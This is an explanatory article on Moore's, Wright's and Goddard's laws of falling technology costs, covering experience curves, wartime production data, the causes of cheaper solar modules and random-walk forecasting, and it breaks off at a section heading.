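# Moore's law, Wright's law and Goddard's law as random-walk models of technological improvement

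## Measuring falling costs, and the origin of the three laws

Moore's law, Wright's law and Goddard's law are three empirical rules for how the cost of a technology falls. Moore's law, in the general form that forecasters now use, says that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law relates cost to cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, and Goddard's law relates it to annual production. For decades people applied these rules by drawing a line through past data and extending it. Later work treats each law as a random walk, in which each year's cost (on a logarithmic scale) equals last year's plus an average change and an unpredictable shock. The law then gives a range of probable future costs instead of a single number.

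Some technologies get cheaper much faster than others, and some do not get cheaper at all. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compare three energy sources. The price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. The cost of electricity from American nuclear plants has roughly doubled or tripled since the industry began in the 1950s. The cost of a watt of solar capacity fell from $256 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013.

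### Unit cost

All three laws concern unit cost, such as the cost of one transistor, one kilogram of polystyrene or one watt of solar module. Comparing unit costs across decades requires adjusting for inflation. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, so its real cost had fallen by a factor of about 2,330 by 2013. Without the adjustment, the factor would be only about 310.

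Cost is what the maker spends and price is what the buyer pays, and the gap between them can change for reasons unrelated to technology. Bruce Henderson, who founded the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), recounts in *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)* that some semiconductor prices in the 1960s fell steadily, while others stayed flat for long periods and then fell steeply. A flat price of that kind may well hide a falling cost. Researchers often have to use prices because outsiders can usually see them more easily than costs. Farmer and Lafond use costs for most of their technologies and prices for a few, and accept that the mixture adds noise.

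The unit also has to stay the same over time. A kilowatt-hour of electricity did the same work in 1950 as it does today, but television sets have changed so much that the price per set misses most of the improvement. Economists can correct for quality with statistical methods, but these need extra data that seldom exist for dozens of products. Farmer and Lafond point out that even the kilowatt-hour is imperfect, because it doesn't measure the benefit of rules that make coal and nuclear plants cleaner and safer but have raised their costs. They kept the doubtful cases because dropping them all would have left little data.

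### Why logarithms

A cost that falls by 10% a year drops by $10 in a year if it starts at $100, but by only $1 if it starts at $10. Plotted in dollars, the cost therefore flattens out, as if progress were stopping. Its logarithm falls in a straight line, because equal percentage changes become equal distances. From here on, y is the natural logarithm of unit cost, and the drift, µ, is the average yearly change in y. A negative drift means that the technology is getting cheaper.

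A drift of µ multiplies the cost by e^µ each year, where e is about 2.718. For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond estimate µ = −0.10. Since e^−0.10 is 0.905, the cost falls by about 9.5% a year. For transistors they estimate µ = −0.50, and e^−0.50 is 0.607, a fall of about 39% a year. The number of years a cost takes to halve is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the size of the drift. That gives 6.9 years for solar modules and 1.4 years, or about 17 months, for transistors.

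| Technology | Drift µ | Change in cost per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | −57% | 10 months |
| Transistors | −0.50 | −39% | 1.4 years |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | −9.5% | 6.9 years |
| Milk (US) | −0.02 | −2% | 35 years |
| Nuclear electricity | +0.13 | +14% | never (doubles in 5.3 years) |

The drifts in the table are Farmer and Lafond's estimates, and the other columns are calculated from them. The drift and the percentage fall are nearly equal in size for technologies that improve slowly, but not for those that improve quickly. For example, a drift of −0.84 is a fall of 57%, not 84%.

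### Cumulative production and the learning rate

Wright's law relates unit cost to experience, meaning cumulative production, rather than to time. The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles.

*Cumulative Average Formulation*, a page by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives an example with a learning rate of 10%. If the first 10 units cost $100 each on average, the first 20 average $90 and the first 40 average $81. These are averages over all units made so far, which is how GAO presents Wright's own version of the rule. The cost of the newest units falls at the same rate. The first 20 units cost $1,800 in total and the first 10 cost $1,000, so the second 10 cost $80 each. The next 20 cost $72 each, which is 10% less.

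On logarithmic scales this relationship is also a straight line, and its slope is Wright's exponent, ω. The learning rate equals 1 − 2^ω. The economist Kazuhiro Mishina studied wartime production of the B-17 bomber at Boeing's Seattle plant. The five aircraft that Boeing delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each, and by August 1944 the average was 15,316. In *Learning by New Experiences*, Mishina fits a line to 40 months of this data and gets ω = −0.472. Two to the power −0.472 is 0.721, so labour per aircraft fell by 27.9% with each doubling of cumulative production.

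Mishina also warns against taking that estimate at face value, because the errors around the fitted line carry over from one month to the next. The same problem arises whenever anyone fits these laws to data. The price the government paid per aircraft fell by about 40% over the programme, while labour hours per aircraft fell by roughly 90%. The price fell less largely because materials made up most of the cost of an aircraft.

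A factory that makes 100 units every year doubles its cumulative production at the end of years 2, 4, 8 and 16, so at a constant learning rate its unit cost falls by a smaller percentage each year. The yearly percentage fall stays steady only if output keeps growing by a constant percentage.

### Wright's aircraft and the experience curve

Theodore Paul Wright was director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, an American aircraft maker, when he published "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes" in 1936. According to Mishina, the mass production of cars and the dream of a family aeroplane seem to have prompted the study. Wright plotted the cost of an aircraft, or one of the components of that cost, against the aircraft's place in the production sequence, and the curves became straight lines on logarithmic scales. The samples were small: one series ran to fewer than 150 aircraft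 and another to fewer than 40. In the notation used here, the law is

y(t) = b + ω x(t)

where x(t) is the logarithm of cumulative production in year t, b is a constant and ω is negative.

Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, traces the idea to military procurement at least ten years before Wright's article, and notes that Wright took care not to call the result a learning curve. Mishina suggests that Wright may have chosen cumulative production because aircraft took so long to build, and in such small numbers, that monthly or yearly output was hardly a usable measure. Wright's data covered repeated manufacture of a fixed design, as *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out. Applying the law to solar panels or transistors, whose designs have changed many times, therefore goes well beyond the original evidence.

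BCG, a management consultancy, was largely responsible for extending the idea to whole industries. Its consultants compared semiconductor prices from a trade association with the industry's accumulated volume. In one group of products, the inflation-adjusted price fell by about 25% each time that volume doubled. BCG named the pattern the experience curve in 1966 to distinguish it from the older learning curve, which covered only direct labour and typically showed labour hours falling by 10 to 15% per doubling. The experience curve was supposed to cover every cost of getting a product to its user, including research, advertising and overheads. In a 1968 essay, BCG said that costs fell by a consistent 20 to 30% per doubling, in constant dollars, and that the decline continued "without limit".

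BCG sold strategy advice that rested on this claim. If the biggest producer always has the lowest cost, market share is worth a great deal, and a firm may do well to price low to gain it. Henderson conceded that the effect still lacked an adequate explanation, but he regarded it as "beyond question". Thompson, reviewing the research, calls the link between unit cost and cumulative output one of the best-documented regularities in economics, but he finds too little direct evidence to conclude from it that firms learn from accumulated experience.

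### Goddard's objection

Charles Goddard, an engineer at Bell Labs, had attacked the same step thirty years earlier. In data from the American integrated-circuit industry, Goddard (1982), in *Debunking the Learning Curve*, showed that every well-behaved learning curve has a counterpart that relates unit cost to the annual rate of production. Goddard called this counterpart the opportunity curve and argued that cause and effect belong there, with economies of scale doing the work. The quarrel was not with the fit of the learning curve. Goddard's complaint was that cumulative production mixes annual production and time in a single variable, and so "hides more than it reveals". The resulting law is

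y(t) = c + γ log q(t)

where q(t) is production in year t, c is a constant and γ, Goddard's exponent, is negative. The percentage fall per doubling of annual production is 1 − 2^γ, by the same arithmetic as the learning rate.

### Moore's components, and costs in general

Moore's law began as an observation about the number of components on a chip. Gordon Moore, then director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, published it in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* in *Electronics* magazine in April 1965. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but crowded chips also fail more often in manufacture, so beyond some point each extra component raises the average cost. At any given time, therefore, some number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. Moore (1965) put that number at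 50 and observed that it had doubled roughly every year. If the doubling continued, it would reach 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, the trend line behind this forecast ran through just five points, from 1959 to 1964. The museum also credits Carver Mead with naming the law.

The article also contains a less often quoted cost forecast. Moore expected the manufacturing cost per component in 1970 to be a tenth of its 1965 level. This implies a drift of about −0.46 a year, close to the −0.50 that Farmer and Lafond later estimated for transistors over 38 years.

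Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, revised his forecast. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the roughly 65,000-fold growth in components since 1959 into its sources. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20, finer lines for about 32, and cleverer circuit and device design for the remaining factor of about 100. Moore thought that design could contribute at most another factor of four, so the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

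The law in its general form concerns falling costs and applies to any technology:

y(t) = a + µt

where a is the log cost in year 0 and µ is the drift. The generalisation came about in steps. Researchers noticed that hard drives were improving exponentially as well, although the physics of a hard drive has little to do with transistor density. Others, including John Lienhard and the team of Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, found exponential improvement in products unrelated to computing, mostly at far slower rates. A constant rate is still an approximation. Farmer and Lafond cite work showing that computing improved at an accelerating pace over long spans, and suggest that the law may hold reasonably well only over periods of 50 years or less.

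### The three equations side by side

The equations look alike, but they need different inputs. Moore's law needs only a date, Wright's law needs the number of units made so far, and Goddard's law needs the year's output, a difference that Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) emphasise in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. A forecaster who wants next year's cost from Wright's or Goddard's law must therefore forecast production as well.

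To see how the laws differ, suppose a device costs $100 and manufacturers have made 1,000 of them, including 200 this year. Let the drift be −0.10 for Moore's law. For the other two, let the cost fall by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production (Wright) or annual production (Goddard), so that ω and γ are both −0.32.

| Next year's production | Moore's law | Wright's law | Goddard's law |
|---|---|---|---|
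| 200 units, as this year | $90.50 | $94.30 | $100.00 |
| 400 units | $90.50 | $89.70 | $80.00 |

If nobody made the devices next year, Moore's law would still predict $90.50 and Wright's law would predict $100. Goddard's law would give no prediction, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. In practice, production usually grows, often smoothly, so the laws are much harder to tell apart in real data than in this table.

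### The Performance Curve Database

Most of the data used to test these laws come from the Performance Curve Database, which Béla Nagy and collaborators built at the Santa Fe Institute. They gathered cost and production figures from research articles, government reports and market research. They included every series they could find in which the unit kept the same function throughout, both production and either cost or price were reported, and the data covered at least ten years without a gap. This gave them 62 series of 10 to 39 years each. They expect the figures to contain sizeable measurement errors, and rely on the number of series to keep those errors from all being in the same direction.

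Other studies use overlapping selections of technologies. Farmer and Lafond removed near-duplicates and added a few series of their own, ending with 66 technologies. Their data run from 1929 to 2013, according to Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) uses 51 products and technologies with data on both experience and cost.

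Of Farmer and Lafond's 66 technologies, 43 are chemicals or metals that they class with chemicals, and only four are computer or electronic hardware. Many of the chemical series end around 1970 because they come from a book that BCG published in 1972. Farmer and Lafond also excluded 13 technologies whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, including crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity, which left 53. That choice suits a study of improving technologies, but it relies on hindsight, because the significance test uses each full series and a forecaster partway through one could not have run it. Error rates from the 53 therefore apply to technologies that did improve, and are a weaker guide to a new technology whose costs might never fall.

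## What each law assumes about why costs fall

Moore's, Wright's and Goddard's laws assume different causes for the falling cost of a technology. Which cause is right usually makes little difference to a forecast if production keeps growing as before, but it matters to a government deciding whether to subsidise solar panels. Wright's and Goddard's laws imply that the extra production from a subsidy would lower the cost, while Moore's law implies that the cost would fall just as much without it.

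### Time, experience and scale

In Moore's law, cost depends only on time. Nagy and colleagues describe this as a postulate that progress is inexorable, because the equation leaves out factors people can control, such as research spending. Time stands in for whatever happens as the years pass, including advances in basic science and better inputs from other industries.

Economists often read Wright's law as learning by doing, in which people get better at making something as they make more of it. On this reading, cumulative production measures the effort that has gone into a technology, and none of the resulting knowledge is lost. Cumulative production cannot fall, so the law never predicts a rise in cost. For example, it predicts that a factory closed for twenty years would reopen with the same costs it had when it closed.

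The economies of scale behind Goddard's law, such as spreading a plant's fixed costs over more units, last only while output stays high. If output halves, unit cost returns to what it was when output was last at that level, regardless of how many units the industry has made since.

Forgetting links Wright's law to Goddard's. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, a study of American production in the Second World War, test a version of experience that fades:

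E(t) = δE(t − 1) + q(t)

Here E is experience, q is output in the period and δ is the share of past experience that survives from one period to the next. When δ = 1, experience is the total ever made, as in Wright's law. When δ = 0, it is current output, and Wright's law becomes Goddard's. Values in between describe an industry that loses part of its knowledge each period, for example when skilled staff leave. If output is constant, any such loss eventually stops the cost from falling, because experience levels off once each period's losses equal its gains.

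Applying Wright's law also means deciding whose experience counts. Modern users usually count world output, which makes sense only if knowledge passes between firms. The evidence that it does is mixed. In reviewing earlier research, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer cite a 1945 study of wartime shipbuilding in which the pace of cost reduction differed more between yards than between types of vessel within a yard. This suggests that much of the knowledge, or the quality of management, stayed local. A later study of 57 ship types found that experience spilled over between yards and between designs, although the size of the effect depended on how the researchers measured it.

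### Sahal's identity

In 1979 Devendra Sahal, who studied technological change, pointed out that Moore's law and Wright's law become the same law when production grows steadily. Suppose that log cost follows Moore's law and that log cumulative production rises by a constant amount r each year:

y(t) = a + µt

x(t) = x(0) + rt

The second equation gives t = (x(t) − x(0))/r. Putting this into the first gives

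y(t) = [a − (µ/r)x(0)] + (µ/r)x(t)

The term in square brackets is a constant, so this is Wright's law with ω = µ/r. The same substitution turns Moore's law into Goddard's, with γ = µ/g, where g is the yearly increase in log annual output.

Under steady growth, g and r are also equal. If output has always grown by a fraction G each year and this year's output is q, then everything made before this year adds up to q/(1 + G) + q/(1 + G)² + … = q/G. Cumulative production is therefore a fixed multiple of annual output and grows at the same rate. All three laws then describe the same straight line, so we could not distinguish them with any amount of data from such an industry.

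Real industries come close to this. Lafond and colleagues estimated the drift of cost (µ), the growth of experience (r) and Wright's exponent for each of 51 products, and compared the estimated exponent with µ/r. The table shows four of these products, with µ/r calculated from Lafond and colleagues' estimates.

| Technology | Drift µ | Growth of experience r | µ/r | Estimated ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
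| Transistors | −0.498 | 0.582 | −0.86 | −0.85 |
| Solar modules | −0.121 | 0.318 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Laser diodes | −0.293 | 0.824 | −0.36 | −0.27 |
| Wind turbines | −0.038 | 0.357 | −0.11 | −0.07 |

The solar drift differs from Farmer and Lafond's −0.10 because it comes from another price series. The match is loose for laser diodes and wind turbines, whose experience grew erratically, and close for the other two, whose experience grew much more smoothly. Nagy and colleagues made the same comparison for their 62 series and found the exponents clustered tightly around µ/r, because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case.

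A good fit to an experience curve is weak evidence that experience lowers cost. For milk, Lafond and colleagues estimate ω = −2.59 (from a performance measure, not a cost), which is a learning rate of 83%. Doubling experience does not itself cut dairy farmers' costs by five-sixths. Experience in this series grew by only 0.7% a year, so one doubling takes about a century, and the estimated learning rate includes a century of improvement from every source.

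### Ten years of frozen output

The laws predict different costs once production stops growing steadily. For solar modules, the estimates in the table above from Lafond and colleagues put the growth of log output at 0.315 a year, so output rose by about 37% annually. By the formula q/G, past experience then equals 1/0.37, or about 2.7, years of current output.

Suppose manufacturers hold output at its current level for ten years. Under Moore's law, cost depends only on time, so log cost still falls by 0.121 a year, which lowers the cost by 70% over the decade (e^−1.21 = 0.30). Under Wright's law, experience rises from 2.7 to 12.7 years' worth of current output, a factor of 4.7, and the cost falls by about 45% (4.7^−0.38 = 0.555). Under Goddard's law, cost depends only on the current rate of output, so the cost doesn't change.

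The next table adds three other paths. Goddard's exponent is µ/g = −0.384, which makes the law agree with the others while growth is steady.

| Output over the next ten years | Moore's law | Wright's law | Goddard's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 37% a year | −70% | −70% | −70% |
| Doubles at once, then stays constant | −70% | −55% | −23% |
| Stays at today's level | −70% | −45% | no change |
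| Halves at once, then stays constant | −70% | −33% | +30% |

If output stops growing, Moore's and Wright's laws both predict that costs will fall by about 11% in the first year. Their predictions diverge gradually, and by the tenth year Wright's law predicts a fall of about 3% a year while Moore's law still predicts 11%. A short interruption in growth would therefore provide little evidence about which law is right.

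The data include few long interruptions in production. Nagy and colleagues note that annual production rarely fell by much in their database, and that more such cases would allow a better test of Goddard's law.

### Why a fitted learning rate can mislead

William Nordhaus, an economist known for his models of climate policy, objected to building experience curves into such models. These models use the curves to let the cost of clean energy depend on policy, so a wrong learning rate would distort the policies they recommend. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, warned that the practice raises major problems. The argument fits in two equations. Here they are in the notation used so far:

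µ = −α + ωr

r = d − εµ

The first equation splits the yearly change in log cost into two parts. One part, α, is progress that would happen at any level of production, and the other, ωr, is the true effect of experience. The second equation describes demand, which would grow by d a year at constant prices and grows faster when prices fall, by an amount that depends on the elasticity ε. The model assumes that price equals cost and that experience grows at the same rate as output.

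Someone who fits an experience curve to this industry measures µ/r, by Sahal's identity. Solving the two equations gives

µ/r = (ωd − α)/(d + εα)

This equals ω, the true effect, only when α is zero. If any progress is unrelated to production, it appears in the fitted curve as an effect of experience.

Suppose an industry has no learning (ω = 0), with α = 0.05, d = 0.10 and ε = 1. Costs fall by about 5% a year for outside reasons, and the lower prices add 5 percentage points to demand growth, so output grows by 15% a year. The fitted exponent is −0.05/0.15 = −0.33, which implies a learning rate of 21%, a typical figure for an industrial experience curve. Yet a subsidy that doubled production would not lower the cost. If the true learning rate were 13% instead of zero, the fitted one would be 28%.

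Price-driven demand can distort the estimate even more. If demand did not grow on its own (d = 0), the formula would reduce to −1/ε whatever the value of ω. The regression would then measure only how buyers respond to price and give no information about learning. Thompson reached a similar conclusion by simulating an industry in which cost depended only on time and on shocks that carried over between periods, and demand responded to price. Experience-curve regressions still found an effect of experience.

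Adding a time trend to the regression alongside experience works badly in practice. Experience is cumulative output, which is smoother than output itself, so its logarithm is almost a straight line in time. This makes the effects of experience and time hard to separate and the estimates unstable. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer report that in Nordhaus's data the experience exponents often lay far outside the plausible range of 0 to −0.5, and some changed more than tenfold when a time trend was added. Nagy and colleagues had the same problem with a combined Moore–Wright formula that Nordhaus had proposed, which fitted past costs well but forecast badly.

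Defenders of experience curves have several answers. In 2007, Söderholm and Sundqvist ran regressions for energy technologies that included research spending as well as experience and time. The time trend mostly absorbed the effect of research, and the experience estimate stayed fairly stable. Another group worked out when a fitted exponent remains usable in climate models even though experience is only a proxy for the real causes. Lafond and colleagues deliberately set reverse causality aside and limit their claim to forecasting. They consider Moore's law just as good as Wright's law for business-as-usual forecasts, and more convenient. They see Wright's law as especially useful for policy, but only if experience really does lower cost.

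None of these answers settles how much experience matters. That takes an industry in which output rose and fell for reasons unrelated to cost.

### War production as a natural experiment

American munitions factories in the Second World War came close to that condition. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and orders followed events on the battlefield. In 1940 the government used twelve criteria, including price, to place contracts. By March 1942 it used three, and price was not among them. Output soared, levelled off and then dropped rather than growing exponentially, so time and experience have a correlation of 0.59 to 0.86 in the wartime data. In an earlier study of the chemical industry, every correlation between the explanatory variables was above 0.90.

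Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer assembled three datasets. The first contains 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit, mostly for aircraft, with some ships and 23 products from the Ford Motor Company archives. The second pairs monthly output with an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products, using a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third contains ten indices of contract prices for branches of the War Department. In their main regressions, they regress the change in log cost on the change in log experience and a constant, which captures progress that depends on time alone.

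They also had to estimate how much each industry had produced before the war. For aircraft, they estimated that American factories had built about 60,000 planes before the war and 300,000 during it, a ratio of 0.2, so they credited each model with prior experience equal to a fifth of its wartime output. The P-61 Black Widow, of which 680 were built, starts with 136 planes of prior experience.

| Data | ω without time trend | ω with time trend | Share of cost fall due to time |
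|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series | −0.25 | −0.22 | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 products | −0.10 | −0.06 | 60% |
| Contract price indices | −0.19 | −0.11 | 54% |

Adding the time trend shrinks the experience effect in all three rows, as Nordhaus's argument implies, and nearly halves it in two of them. With the trend, the learning rates are about 14%, 4% and 7%. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer conclude that experience and time contributed about equally, and the version published two years later, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), has the same conclusion.

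The labour-hours result is the most solid. The estimate for contract prices is fragile because the experience effect vanishes when each branch gets its own time trend. However, the margin of error is wide enough to include the original figure. Changing the assumptions about pre-war production mostly raises the share due to time, up to about 70%. Allowing experience to fade also raises that share somewhat, but doesn't improve the fit much.

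Goddard's law does poorly in this test, because monthly output has a negligible effect in all three sets of data once experience and time are in the regression. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, began in May 1943 and peaked that September at 400 a month. It had dropped steeply by the spring of 1944 and never regained its peak, yet the labour needed per car kept falling more or less continuously. Mishina found that productivity at Boeing's Seattle plant stopped growing when B-17 output was cut back, but that pattern does not hold across the larger sample. Monthly swings in output at existing factories are also a narrow test of economies of scale, which may come mainly from building larger factories.

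The wartime setting limits how far the results apply to modern policy. Most of the products had fixed designs, like the aircraft in Wright's data, and contracts that reimbursed costs gave firms little reason to economise. There were no monthly figures for research spending on each product, so some of the effect attributed to experience or time may be due to research. The study also does not establish how experience lowered costs, since anything that grows along with production would produce the same estimate.

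In *Learning by necessity* (2024), Ilzetzki finds that American plants met surging wartime demand by improving their production methods, contracting work out and reducing absenteeism, mainly when they were short of capacity. If pressure from demand raised productivity in this way, two plants with the same cumulative output could have quite different costs, depending on how much pressure each had faced.

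### Research that follows the market, and research that precedes it

Cumulative production can also predict cost because it predicts where firms spend their research money. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000), in *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, estimated learning curves for 221 specialty chemicals made by one Fortune 500 company. They then used the company's cost and research records, and the views of its staff, to find out why some products had steeper curves than others. The link between cost and experience was strongest for products that had received specific cost-cutting initiatives, above all research on the manufacturing process.

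The company directed its process research to high-volume products because a saving of a cent per kilogram is worth more on a large future output than on a small one. Products that had sold a lot in the past were likely to sell a lot in the future, but experience in producing them had generally neither prompted the research nor guided it. The study covers a single firm, but it had records of which projects lowered which costs, which industry-wide studies lack.

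If experience curves generally arise this way, a subsidy could still lower costs, provided firms expect the larger market to last. A purchase that firms expected to be one-off would add just as much to cumulative production but give them much less incentive to invest. Wright's law gives the same forecast in both cases.

In *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, Funk and Magee (2015) examined 13 technologies whose cost and performance improved significantly while nobody was producing them commercially. They attribute the gains to deliberate research that created new materials, changed processes and made features smaller. Wright's law cannot explain these gains, because cumulative commercial production was zero throughout. Funk and Magee chose the technologies because they had improved without production, so the study shows that such progress is possible but not how common it is.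 Lafond and colleagues cite work by Magee and others on fields where costs fell exponentially, as Moore's law predicts, even though experience, measured there by yearly patent output, did not grow exponentially.

### Taking the cost of a solar module apart

Regressions treat a technology as a black box. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, instead wrote an engineering formula for the cost of a solar module and tracked each of its variables. The formula adds the cost of silicon, the cost of other materials such as glass and metal pastes, and the costs that depend on plant size, including labour and electricity, then divides the sum by the watts that the usable modules deliver. Doubling the size of a plant lowers the size-dependent costs per module by about 17%. They filled in the formula for 1980, 2001 and 2012, when modules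 cost $29.07, $4.08 and $1.08 per watt in 2015 dollars.

Many variables changed at once, so the method has to divide the fall in cost among them. It averages the starting and final values of each part of the cost by dividing the difference between them by the difference between their logarithms, then multiplies this average by the logarithm of the ratio by which a variable changed that part. Between 1980 and 2001, module efficiency (the share of sunlight converted into electricity) rose from 8% to 13%. The average costs of silicon, other materials and plant were $3.48, $3.91 and $4.94 per watt, totalling $12.33. These costs are inversely proportional to efficiency, so its contribution is $12.33 × ln(13/8), or about $6, which is 24% of the total fall.

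From 1980 to 2012, higher efficiency accounted for 23% of the decline in module costs and cheaper non-silicon materials for 21%. Lower silicon prices contributed 16%, thinner and less wasteful use of silicon 14%, larger wafers 11%, larger plants 11% and fewer rejected units 7%. These shares add up to more than 100% because a small item raised costs. From 2001 to 2012, the typical plant grew from 13 to 1,000 megawatts of modules a year, and plant size accounted for 36% of the decline.

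Kavlak and colleagues then assigned each of these changes to a broader cause. They counted changes that needed a laboratory or an experimental production line as research and development, and small gains from routine manufacturing as learning by doing. On this basis, research and development accounts for 59% of the decline, economies of scale for 22% and learning by doing for 7%. The assignment involves judgement. They split the savings on non-silicon materials evenly between research and scale, for instance, and concede that learning by doing may also have helped to enlarge wafers and save silicon. Their ranking of the causes held up under other plausible assignments.

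The results also depend on the cost formula. Gregory Nemet's earlier decomposition treated all costs as dependent on plant size and attributed 46% of the decline from 1980 to 2001 to larger plants. Kavlak and colleagues put the share at 8%. Both studies found only a small role for learning by doing.

Learning in the narrow sense thus explains little of solar power's progress, even though Wright's law fits the solar data with a learning rate of 23%. Production may still have caused much of the cost decline by paying for research and larger plants. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies that enlarged the market, such as guaranteed prices for solar electricity, account for about 60% of the decline. That figure combines the effects of scale and learning by doing with half the effect of research, assuming that private firms did half of the effective research in response to the market. If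 private research had achieved nothing, the share would drop to about a third. They also estimate that up to 23% of the decline came from outside the solar industry, largely from semiconductor makers, whose rejected wafers supplied solar manufacturers for years. A solar subsidy would not have produced that part, which is closer to the steady improvement over time that Moore's law describes.

The solar cell researcher Martin Green (2019) questions whether a decomposition of this kind can explain the outcome at all. In *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, he argues that it overlooks the chance interactions of people and events without which solar power would probably still be expensive. The two accounts are partly about different things. The engineering formula identifies which changes made modules cheaper, while Green argues that those changes might never have come together. If he is right,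 solar's smooth past cost curve makes the decline look more certain than it was.

Recent work on electrolysers, which split water to make hydrogen, applies the same approach to a technology with a much shorter record. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) criticises the standard experience curve for using cumulative deployment as an all-encompassing proxy, when different components may get cheaper through different mechanisms. It is also uncertain whether learning is local or global, and whether different types of electrolyser share it. The answers determine which units belong in the cumulative total, so a forecaster has to settle these questions before using Wright's law to predict costs. Someone who assumes that all types learn together starts with a larger total, so each new plant adds a smaller percentage to it and lowers the predicted cost by less.

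## Moore's law as a random walk with drift

Moore's law is the simplest of the three laws to turn into a forecast with error bars because it needs no production figures. The percentage by which costs fall varies from year to year, and the width of the error bars depends on what happens after an unusual year. A fitted trend line assumes that costs return to the trend, while a random walk with drift assumes that the deviation is permanent.

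### The trend line and the random walk

The traditional method fits a straight line to the logarithm of past costs:

y(t) = y(0) + µt + e(t)

Here e(t) is the deviation in year t, which has no effect on any other year. Statisticians call this a trend-stationary model. The random walk with drift starts from the previous year's cost instead:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + µ + n(t)

where n(t) is that year's random shock. If every shock were zero, both equations would give the same straight line. Writing out the walk one year at a time, as in the Utrecht University tutorial *Deterministic versus stochastic trends*, shows where they differ:

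y(1) = y(0) + µ + n(1)

y(2) = y(0) + 2µ + n(1) + n(2)

y(3) = y(0) + 3µ + n(1) + n(2) + n(3)

In a random walk with drift, the cost in year 3 includes every shock up to that year, whereas in a fixed-trend model it includes only that year's deviation from the trend.

Suppose a device costs $100 in year 0 and µ is −0.10. A shock of +0.20 hits the log cost in year 3, and one of −0.10 in year 5.

| Year | Shock | Cost, trend line | Cost, random walk |
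|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| 1 | none | $90.50 | $90.50 |
| 2 | none | $81.90 | $81.90 |
| 3 | +0.20 | $90.50 | $90.50 |
| 4 | none | $67.00 | $81.90 |
| 5 | −0.10 | $54.90 | $67.00 |
| 6 | none | $54.90 | $60.70 |

In year 3 the cost is $90.50 in both models, 22% more than without the shock. In year 4 the trend-line cost returns to its no-shock level, but the random-walk cost stays 22% higher than it would have been until the second shock cancels half of the first.

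The two models therefore give different forecasts. In year 3, a forecaster using the trend line expects the cost to return to the line, which means falling 26% in a single year, to $67.00. A forecaster using the random walk expects the usual fall of 9.5%, to $81.90. In a random walk, the cost has no tendency to return to the old line, so the best starting point for a forecast is the latest observation. *Simple forecasting models*, a Duke University teaching page, describes each value of a random walk as a random step away from "its last recorded position".

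The Utrecht tutorial illustrates a random walk with drift using a student who tries to learn ten new foreign words a day and sometimes forgets old ones. The student's vocabulary tomorrow depends on how many words they know today, not on how many they had planned to know. Manufacturing knowledge plausibly works the same way, since a better process introduced this year will still be there next year. A temporary shortage of a raw material is more like a deviation from a trend line, because the cost comes back down when the shortage ends. Real cost series probably contain both kinds of disturbance.

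### Choosing between them

Economists' formal tests for whether shocks persist need long time series. Farmer and Lafond often had only 15 or 20 years of cost data for a technology, too few for the tests to work well.

If costs scattered independently around a fixed trend line, a year of unusually high cost would normally be followed by a large fall, and successive yearly changes would have a correlation of −0.5. Farmer and Lafond estimated the correlation parameter for each of their 53 improving technologies and set aside eight extreme estimates. Of the other 45, 35 were positive, meaning that successive changes tended to move together. This counts against independent scatter around a line. It is weaker evidence against a trend line with deviations that last for several years, because such a model looks much like a random walk in a short series.

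Farmer and Lafond also report that the random walk forecasts better on average, especially over short horizons. Nagy and colleagues used trend lines on a very similar set of technologies, and their short-term forecasts were less accurate. Lafond and colleagues ran several tests on the relationship between cost and experience. The tests generally favoured a model of yearly changes over one of levels, but they describe them as less than rigorous because the series are so short.

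Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, derived formulas for how much forecast error grows when the wrong model is chosen. With 33 years of data, as Farmer and Lafond had for solar modules, the formulas imply that if costs follow a random walk, a fitted trend line has about 5.5 times the random walk's expected squared error one year ahead, but only 1.4 times at 17 years. If costs follow a trend line, the random walk has about 1.8 times the trend line's expected squared error at one year and 2.5 times at 17. Accuracy alone is therefore a weak reason to prefer the random walk for long-range forecasts.

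A stronger reason to use a random walk is that its error bars are more cautious than a trend line's. Clements and Hendry simulated series of 100 periods that followed a random walk, with average growth of 2.5% per period and shocks of 5%, and fitted trend lines to them. The standard formula put the uncertainty of the slope at 0.04 percentage points, but the fitted slopes varied by 0.51, twelve times as much. When they made the opposite mistake and applied a random walk to trend-line data, the formula overstated the uncertainty about tenfold. Caution is useful here because, according to Chatfield's *Prediction Intervals* (1998), forecasters' intervals tend to be too narrow, since models usually predict new data less well than they fit old data.

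### A drift from two end points

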